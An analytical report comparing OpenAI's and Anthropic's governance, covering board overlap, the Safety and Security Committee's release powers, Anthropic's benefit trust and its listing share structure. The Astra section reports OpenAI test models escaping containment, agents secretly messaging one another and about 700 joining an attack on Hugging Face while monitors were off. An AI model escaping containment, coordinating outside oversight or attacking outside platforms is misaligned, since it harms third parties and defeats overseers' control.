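It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers, because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". The rule surely covers testing and releasing a dangerous model, but Not For Private Gain regrets that the text does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's interests might also conflict with the mission. The group has asked whether the Foundation's safety committee had any say over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

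Another condition bars the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, from being a director of the company. Kolter was chair when the restructuring took effect and still is. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive.

Delaware and California both wanted at least one director besides the SSC's chair to be off the company's board within a year, but their wording differs. Delaware's list requires the Foundation to have at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Paragraph 14 of California's agreement requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the board of the nonprofit (the "NFP").

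Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's version, about seven weeks before the deadline. California's version is harder to apply to him because he was not a director when OpenAI signed the agreement. Read literally, it seems to require an existing director to give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI's description of a second director who would "transition" to serving only the Foundation supports this reading. But "current" could also mean in office at the deadline, and Bonta's staff may have accepted that. Moving an existing director would have left eight people serving on both boards, whereas adding Christiano left nine.

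A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and, in the board's judgement, have no relationship or interest that could compromise them. Altman is the only executive on the board, so the board easily passes the first test. The second test is weaker because the directors apply it to one another. For example, they could decide that running a bank that buys OpenAI's products does not compromise a director.

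The attorneys general can enforce these commitments more easily than they could have enforced the old nonprofit's general duty to its purpose, because they can start with a specific breach and don't have to prove that OpenAI has failed in its duty to humanity. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its Class N rights. Senior managers must be available to Bonta's office every quarter. Disputes over the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

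### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission, accusing the company and Altman of abandoning it for commercial gain, particularly through their partnership with Microsoft. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) values the claim at $150 billion. In May the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case.

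Such a deadline, called a statute of limitations, usually runs from when the claimant knew or should have known about the harm. It protects people from having to defend old decisions after memories have faded and others have come to rely on those decisions. Musk filed the case in 2024. Altman had sent him a draft announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, so Musk had known the outline of the commercial structure for about five years.

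The verdict therefore did not decide the central accusation. The jury also did not judge whether the October 2025 structure protects the charity's purpose well enough, and no court has yet ruled on what a donor could win if he sued in time.

The result does not prevent the attorneys general from acting, because they were not parties to the case and California's promise not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told Bonta's office. In practice, the outcome leaves the two of them as the main outside enforcers of OpenAI's mission. Both are elected officials with many other duties, and their successors may care less about AI.

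The trial did produce some of the best evidence about how the Foundation supervises the company, because Taylor and Kolter had to testify.

### From the Safety Advisory Group to the SSC

OpenAI created the SSC on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after dissolving the Superalignment team. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, accused the company when he left of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The committee's first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, who was therefore helping to supervise his own decisions. OpenAI (2024) asked the committee to send recommendations to the full board after 90 days.

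In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) into an independent oversight committee. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members, and the committee gained the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, Peters reported for The Verge. The attorneys general later based their conditions on this committee and insisted that it remain part of the nonprofit.

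Release decisions begin well below the board. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. Staff test a new model, and the internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether it has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and Altman can reject the group's advice.

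The SSC ranks above him. The company's leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases. It can ask for more evidence, order additional safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets every threshold in the framework. This last power matters because OpenAI writes the thresholds and could otherwise satisfy the committee by loosening them.

It is less clear whether a model can be released if the committee does nothing. California's agreement describes an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions, which suggests that a release needs the committee's consent. It also describes an authority to halt releases, which suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. A busy group of part-time directors would be a much stronger check if their consent were required, because a release would have to wait for them. A contract between the Foundation and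 the company sets out the right in detail, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's powers.

Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up models "in many other times as well". He recalled no resistance from the company. His testimony is evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. It would be more persuasive if the public knew which models he meant and how long the delays lasted, since a company that accepts a two-week delay may still resist a six-month one.

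The committee's other difficulty is staffing. Its members have other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no sign by September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had no chief executive either. But California's agreement requires the company to provide any staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board decide if the two disagree. The directors could probably get the SSC its own technical team by asking for one.

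### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

The SSC faced its hardest known test in the summer of 2026. Models that OpenAI was evaluating had escaped their isolated test environments, and agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and its automated monitors had not been running on the tests.

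This happened before any release, so the power to halt a release was of little use. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops its models, and it could have required stronger containment if it had heard about earlier escapes. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about them. After the attack, the company announced that the SSC would oversee the investigation.

Weeks later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, its next major model. A model at that level, the highest in OpenAI's framework, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused some training and testing while it strengthened its safeguards.

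Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, welcomed the pause. She argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same article lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Their departures are also a problem for the SSC, which depends on people in such jobs to report test results.

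OpenAI then confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to test its protections. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

The SSC's part in this is unclear. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra. If so, it presumably reviewed the model and accepted the safeguards, or at least decided not to stop the release. But this authority does not show that the committee asked for the August delay or for any change to the model. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents when the report appeared.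 He described two formal delays when he testified in court in May, so Astra's August delay was not one of them. Christiano joined only the week after the release.

Even less is public about the committee's role in the next decision, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. That the explanation came from an executive suggests the company may have stopped the model itself before the SSC needed to intervene. The committee's questions may instead have contributed to the decision, as Kolter testified they had with earlier models.

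### Nine people on two boards

The Foundation's greatest power is to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If a simple majority is enough to remove a company director, Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need to persuade four of those nine to vote against a fellow board member.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the final restructuring protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did, but she worries about the people who serve on both boards. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker. A director who spends most meetings discussing revenue, customers and a possible stock-market listing may gradually come to see the Foundation's interests as the same as the company's, without consciously choosing money over safety. California's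 agreement requires these directors to attend annual training on their separate duties, which is sensible but seems a small remedy.

When the restructuring took effect, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen made a harsher criticism in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors tried to assert control by dismissing the chief executive and failed. Kolter's later testimony about delays also counts against his claim. But testimony from Taylor, who chairs both boards, partly supports Weissman. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

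OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance", and there is a reasonable case for it. The 2023 board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter and could not tell whether Altman's reports about safety reviews were true. Directors who also sit on the company's board routinely see its budgets, plans and contracts. They can raise a safety problem while a product is still in development, when it is easier to fix. Two boards with no members in common might also distrust each other, and in a crisis the one with the staff and the computers would have the advantage.

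Kolter and Christiano's position weakens this argument, however. As observers, they can attend the company's board meetings without voting or owing a duty to its shareholders. If Kolter can get all the information he needs this way, so could most of the other Foundation directors. Shared knowledge is a good reason for them to attend these meetings, but it does not explain why nine of them need to vote on both boards.

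California's agreement guarantees Kolter's access to meetings and information because he chairs the SSC, whereas Christiano is an ordinary member of the committee whose observer's seat comes from the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano had joined both boards, but the Foundation's notice makes clear that he has no vote at the company. The two men have most influence on the SSC. D'Angelo and Nakasone, who sit on both boards, were still members of it in June 2026, and Seligman was a member in 2024. If the committee has no other members, a majority would be three votes whether or not she is still on it. Kolter and Christiano would then need just one more director to halt a release, which is much easier than removing a company director.

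Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on training models with human feedback, which shapes much of ChatGPT's behaviour. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has kept his government post but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

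In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three years. He worries that AI systems will soon do AI research by themselves and improve faster than anyone can make them safe. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

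Some people in AI safety objected to the appointment anyway. One commenter, also once affiliated with OpenAI, argued that such ties had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Another asked whether he had signed the company's restrictive departure agreement when he left. He said he had signed the standard one and owns no OpenAI shares. The exchange was about whether he would speak publicly if the committee failed. He may now have more influence inside OpenAI, but because directors have to keep many things confidential, he may also be less free to warn people outside it.

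Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC is still difficult to judge this way, because outsiders can see which models OpenAI releases but not what the committee asked for beforehand.

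## Anthropic's trust that elects directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees are outsiders who own no Anthropic shares. At OpenAI, the equivalent power belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, most of whose directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise.

Anthropic's investment documents from 2021, the year it was founded, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Between those dates, Anthropic and its lawyers looked for weaknesses in the plan, and the committee became a trust.

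### Why Anthropic separated votes from ownership

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that directors of ordinary companies face pressure to put shareholders' financial interests first, because shareholders can elect, remove and sue them, and companies often pay them partly in shares.

That may do little harm when the people a company affects can bargain with it. Customers can demand a lower price, and workers can ask for more pay or leave. But if someone used an AI model to start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have signed a contract with the company that built it. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Anthropic expected AI's externalities, both good and bad, to be unusually large, and thought that the law had not yet adapted to them.

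Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed Anthropic's directors to consider the public's interests, but only shareholders could replace directors who ignored those interests. A director could legally have supported delaying a model for the public's benefit, but would still have answered to investors who lost money from the delay. The trust was meant to make most directors answerable to people whose wealth doesn't depend on the share price.

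Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the trust, add in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders thought safety and profit went together, because Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The company therefore expected the trust to stay out of ordinary business and deal with rare, extreme decisions. For example, the trust could make sure that Anthropic's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than put being first to market above everything else.

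The belief that safety and profit seldom conflict probably made the trust easier for investors to accept, because a trust that intervenes only in such conflicts would then cost shareholders very little. If the conflicts are frequent, the investors agreed to an arrangement that costs them much more.

### How the trust works

The trust has five trustee positions. During a funding round in 2023, Anthropic changed its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which lets it elect and remove certain directors. The stock has no economic rights, so the trustees gain nothing from it if Anthropic prospers. Investors also got the right to elect a director of their own in that round.

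Most trusts exist for particular people, such as the children of whoever set them up. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware allows, and its purpose matches Anthropic's own, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must use their powers to see that the company strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation. That balance includes shareholders' returns, so the trustees cannot pursue safety without regard to them.

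Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing allows them to renew their terms without limit. The annual vote forces the trustees to reconsider one another, but it also lets a majority quietly drop a colleague who disagrees with them.

Anthropic has some influence over who becomes a trustee. Its board chose the first five after a year-long search. For later appointments, the trustees have had to consult the company's directors and chief executive, and under the prospectus they must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. But the trustees make the final choice by majority vote.

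They also have a right to any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, although the company may refuse a request in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. A written right of this kind could be valuable, given how poorly informed OpenAI's old board was.

Anthropic must warn the trust before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter shortly before the listing, gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The warning does not give the trust a veto, so trustees who objected to a transfer would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace the directors in time.

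### The trustees and their fields

Nine people have served as trustees. The dates come mostly from Anthropic's announcements and two Fortune articles, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two articles give different months for when Ben Bernanke joined.

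| Trustee | Field | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health; head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | – |
| Jason Matheny | Policy research and national security; head of RAND | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment; founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | International development; head of Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
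| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security; head of the Center for a New American Security | After mid-2024 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs; former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | June or July 2026 | – |
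| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; former dean of science at Harvard | October 2026 | – |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute (he is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board). DeepMind's ethics board had a similar difficulty. Going by these dates, the trust has had fewer than its full five members since Matheny left, and at times only three.

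None of the four current trustees works mainly on AI alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's registration for the listing, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, "not an AI safety body". Anthropic in effect replies that AI will affect health, security and society as a whole, so the trustees should come from a wide range of fields. This has some merit, because trustees choose directors and don't test models themselves, and an economist or a public-health expert may be a good judge of people. But trustees also need to notice if their directors are asking the wrong questions about a model, which is harder without a specialist among them.

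Bernanke, at least, seems to take the danger of superhuman AI seriously. A commenter on a 2024 critique of the trust noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that such AI would probably kill everyone.

Cuéllar's departure raises a different problem. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment to the trust in January, he planned to return to Stanford University in the summer. Instead, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August. He had no financial stake in the company as a trustee, and there is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced him. Still, a trustee who may want to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even though trustees can't hold shares. A waiting period between the two roles would weaken that incentive.

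Trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Their pay doesn't rise with the share price, so "financially disinterested" fairly describes their position towards investors. But a trustee loses this pay if the others decline to renew his term.

### The planned schedule and the appointments

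Anthropic planned to increase the trust's power in stages. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. In any case, it would elect a majority within four years, by 2027. Anthropic thought a young company worked best with simple governance, and it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design.

The public learned the intermediate dates only in 2024. According to a press report quoted in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), the trust would control two of five seats in July that year and three in November. The table compares those dates with the directors the trust had actually chosen, counting Chris Liddell among them, as loops does.

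| Date | Seats under the trust's control | Directors it had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 1 of 5 | Jay Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Jay Kreps |
| January 2026 | 3 of 5 | Kreps and Reed Hastings |
| February 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings and Chris Liddell |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Vas Narasimhan |
| Late May 2026 | 4 of 7 | Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan |

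Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, joined the board in 2024, around the time Stein-Perlman's critique appeared. One commenter suspected that Anthropic had rushed the announcement in response, but Stein-Perlman thought the timing was probably a coincidence. He was more concerned that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, left the board at the same time, keeping it at four members.

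By November 2024 the trust apparently had the right to fill a majority of the seats, but it did not do so for another 17 months. Stein-Perlman believes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, held one of the trust's three seats and that the trust never replaced her. If so, the trust left an executive in a seat intended to make the board more independent of the company.

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority". It did not list them. Everyone agreed that they included Kreps, Hastings (a co-founder of Netflix) and Narasimhan, but a majority of the seven-member board requires four. The fourth is most likely Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a White House official in Donald Trump's first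 term. When Anthropic announced his appointment in February, it did not say who had appointed him. Because ordinary shareholders elected the two Amodeis and investors elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, an investment firm, loops inferred that the trust had appointed Liddell. Stein-Perlman guessed that Anthropic was still counting Daniela Amodei toward the majority.

loops's explanation fits better with the charter, which Zinner says has given the trust four seats since February. But it is odd that outsiders had to work this out by elimination. The whole purpose of the trust is to give certain directors a different source of authority, and the public needs to know which directors they are.

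The trust obtained its majority well before the 2027 deadline, but much later than the schedule reported in 2024.

### The empty seat after Kreps left

The trust's majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest. That left six directors on a board of seven. The trust had elected three of them (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan), and shareholders had elected the other three (Razavi and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei). The charter let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break ties if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest.

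Suppose Anthropic wanted to sign a large contract that needed the board's approval, and the three directors elected by the trust opposed it while the other three supported it. Under the usual Delaware rule, a tied motion fails, so the trust-elected directors could block the contract. Under Anthropic's charter, Dario Amodei could approve it despite the tie. If the trust had filled Kreps's seat with someone who also opposed the contract, the trust-elected directors would win by four votes to three.

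To hold back a model that executives were about to release, however, the trust-elected directors would have needed to pass a motion themselves. Three votes out of six would not have been enough, even without the tie-breaking rule.

The outcome of a motion to dismiss Dario Amodei could have depended on whether he attended the meeting. He would surely have had a conflict of interest, so he could not have broken the tie. If he had attended and abstained, three votes in favour from the six directors present would have fallen short of the majority that Delaware law normally requires. If he had stayed away, the same three votes would have passed the motion by three to two.

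These examples assume that directors vote with whoever chose them, and there is no evidence that Anthropic's do. All the directors owe the same duties to the company. Narasimhan could easily agree with the Amodeis about a release, and Razavi could vote for caution. But the founders and lawyers who created the trust evidently thought that the power to choose directors mattered, and for several months the trust did not use all of it.

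Only the trust could fill the vacancy, and it could have done so at any time. The seat was still empty in late October, five months after Kreps left, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The trust had only three trustees between Cuéllar's departure in August and Stubbs's arrival in October, which may have slowed the search. It is unclear whether the trust has since filled the seat.

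It is also unclear whether the tie-breaking rule survived the new charter that Anthropic adopted for its listing. Under that charter, the trust still elects four of the seven directors, and a special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the vote for the other three. If the rule survived, any future vacancy in one of the trust's seats could have the same effect.

### Who can overrule the trust

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2024 was that shareholders could apparently change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent. Even if shareholders never used this power, it might deter trustees from appointing a director whom investors disliked. His second complaint was that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the majority that shareholders would need. He found it hard to think of an innocent reason for withholding the required percentage.

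Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to the trust:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of the shareholders could act alone.

The third was a "failsafe" against the trustees. The supermajority it required would rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected less need for experiments and higher stakes by then.

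Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they would not count towards any supermajority. The same was true of a large early stake that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed. His statement addressed the fear that Amazon and Google could together use the failsafe to abolish the trust, but it did not identify which shareholders could.

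Stein-Perlman was also puzzled that some shareholders could "enforce" the trust. This right is probably less threatening than it sounds. The right lets them make the trustees follow the trust's rules, but it does not let them choose directors. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could take a negligent trustee to court, so the law has to let somebody else do it. Anthropic can, and so can groups of shareholders that have owned enough of the company for long enough. The public cannot, even though the trust exists partly for its benefit.

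In October 2026, loops searched Anthropic's charter for the override and did not find it. Turning the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter also mentioned an unpublished voting agreement, which could in principle have restricted whom the trustees appointed.

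The Wall Street Journal made a similar complaint on 22 October. Its article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the trust opaque and said that it operated under undisclosed terms and could block important decisions. The claim about blocking decisions may overstate the trust's power. Weinberg and Pau found only one major formal power, electing most of the board, and the charter that loops examined gave the trust a right to be warned about certain decisions.

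Four days later Anthropic registered for its listing and published the trust agreement as an exhibit, along with an agreement among the founders, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. This largely met the demand for disclosure, more than three years after the trust began. Before then, Anthropic had used the trust to reassure employees, customers and the public, who could not verify its strength.

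### The trust's position after the listing

The new rules protect the trust from outside investors better than critics expected in 2024, but they give the founders and employees more power over it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its listing, says that the Class T directors form a majority of the board. However, if the trust nominates someone for the "designated" seat, one of its four, or tries to remove that seat's holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq-listed companies normally need independent directors on that committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board.

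The condition matters because a majority of the seven seats takes four, and the trust can fill only three freely. The co-founders' special share normally determines who fills another three. The designated director could therefore have the deciding vote in any dispute between the two groups, and the trust cannot be sure of choosing that person.

If a dispute over the seat went to the employees, the founders would probably start with an advantage, as Sam Altman did with OpenAI's staff in 2023. Anthropic's employees work with the Amodeis and may rarely meet a trustee. Many also own shares, which would make them think about the cost of a long delay. But a lot of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and they might back the trust if its objection was about safety.

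The reported threshold for removing the trust altogether is 85%. If that refers to the general shareholder vote, the founders could block a removal with their 50.1%. To remove the trust, they would need 34.9 of the remaining 49.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the votes attached to ordinary shares, some of which they own.

On this reading, Stein-Perlman's original fear is mostly out of date, because investors who wanted faster releases could not abolish the trust unless the founders agreed. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, though he may partly have the designated seat in mind. Either way, the trust would be weakest in a dispute with popular founders, when an independent body would be most useful.

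Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the trust's special stock disappears or goes to someone who doesn't share its mission. Reuters reported that in either case, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. OpenAI's history suggests that a written purpose is much less useful without someone who wants to enforce it.

### Why trustees need a check

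Stein-Perlman objected mainly to the secrecy around the trust, and did not argue that it should be as powerful as possible. He accepted that somebody else might need to intervene if it collapsed or did something illegitimate.

When the trust had three members in August 2026, two of them formed a majority and could have chosen new trustees. A funding round in May had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If those two had made a serious mistake, no public or shareholder vote could have removed them, which strengthens the case for a check on the trust. OpenAI's old nonprofit board had the same weakness.

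The trust was also an experiment. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was not yet ready to hold the design up as an example because it wanted to see how the trust worked. It allowed for amendments because it is rare to get "something like this right on the first try".

So some way of correcting the trustees is reasonable, but it is hard to decide who should have that power. Investors would gain from faster releases, and the founders answer to the directors the trust elects. Employees are somewhere in between, since they own shares but also see the risks up close. A court, a regulator or an attorney general would be more independent, but none of them has a power over Anthropic's trust like the one California and Delaware negotiated over OpenAI. In a sense, Anthropic's designers have chosen to rely mainly on insiders to check the trustees.

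### Influence on releases

The trust does not approve models. According to the filing, it has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Any influence it has on a release must come through advice or its choice of directors.

A person familiar with the matter told Weinberg and Pau that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. By 2024 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, committed the company to sharing the results of its safety evaluations promptly with both the board and the trust. A designated member of staff also had to send them a quarterly report noting any failures to follow the policy. Stein-Perlman welcomed these reports but thought they were much less important than board seats.

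The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both hold trust-elected seats, if loops is right about Liddell. The trust could therefore learn about a skipped test from a quarterly report, ask Anthropic for the details and raise the matter with directors it had chosen. If they did nothing, the trust could replace them.

This could take weeks, and a company can release a model in a day. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can halt a launch. Its chair has testified about delays it asked for, but no Anthropic trustee has given similar testimony about the trust delaying or changing a model. The trustees may have been persuasive in private, or Anthropic's executives may have been cautious enough that the trustees seldom needed to object. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective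 altruism forum, argues that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety arrangements do.

Commenters on Stein-Perlman's post disagreed about whether the trust could make Anthropic pause for months or years. One doubted that Amazon and Google would have invested billions if they thought it could. Another replied that investors often accept a small chance of losing everything, and may have judged a long pause unlikely. The companies' investment is therefore weak evidence about the trust's legal power, but it suggests that they did not expect the trustees to use that power often.

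## How Anthropic's stock-market listing divided control

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 956 million new shares to the public at $83 each, and its seven co-founders sold nearly 24 million of their own, according to *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders control the vote for the other three, although buyers on that scale would normally get some influence over who runs the company.

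The founders had no extra votes before the listing. In August Weinberg and Pau reported that Anthropic was preparing special shares to protect its leaders from outside pressure. The next month the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Those shareholders were giving up voting power they already had, while new investors could read the terms and decide not to buy.

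### Five classes of stock

The new charter separates the right to share in Anthropic's profits from the right to vote. The table combines Anthropic's October registration statement with details from Zinner about the final November prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | General shareholder matters, including three directors; all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
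| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters, which appear to include disputes over one of the trust's seats | None |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders, which has the only share | General shareholder matters, including three directors, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
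| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | The election and removal of four directors | None |

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, Zinner reports, but neither has an ordinary vote because they hold Class N shares. The seven private buyers, who included Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, also received Class N. These shares generally become Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer. A large sale by Amazon would therefore reduce the voting weight of every other Class A share, but not the founders' 50.1%.

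Some of these companies instead have influence through their contracts to supply chips, computing capacity or finance. The contracts determine when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, Microsoft helped to decide who ran OpenAI in 2023 by offering to hire its staff, even though Microsoft had no seat on the board.

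### Two elections

Once the trustees agree on a candidate for one of their four seats, the other shareholders cannot block that candidate, because only the trust's Class T share counts in the election. If the trust fills all four seats, its directors outnumber the others by four to three. The trust's control of the designated seat is less certain, because employees may get a vote on it.

Suppose the founders want to keep Dario Amodei, the chief executive, in one of the other three seats, but every public shareholder votes for a rival. Assume for simplicity that there are 10 billion Class A shares and the public owns them all. The rival gets 10 billion votes, which the charter treats as 49.9% of the total. The founders' Class F share carries the remaining 50.1%, or about 10.04 billion votes, so Amodei wins by roughly 40 million. The founders would win the other two seats by the same margin.

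If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the founders' single share would carry about 11.04 billion votes, so new stock cannot dilute their majority. Their actual majority is larger than in the example because, according to Lichtenberg, each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of about 1.7 billion. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so the founders' combined stake must be close to 10%. They therefore control more than half of the general vote with about a tenth of the economic value.

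Anthropic told buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. But the people who bought in the public offering own only about 5 or 6% of the company, so they would have been a small minority even if every share had carried one vote. The special share takes more power from early investors and employees, who might otherwise have been able to outvote the founders.

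### As the founders leave

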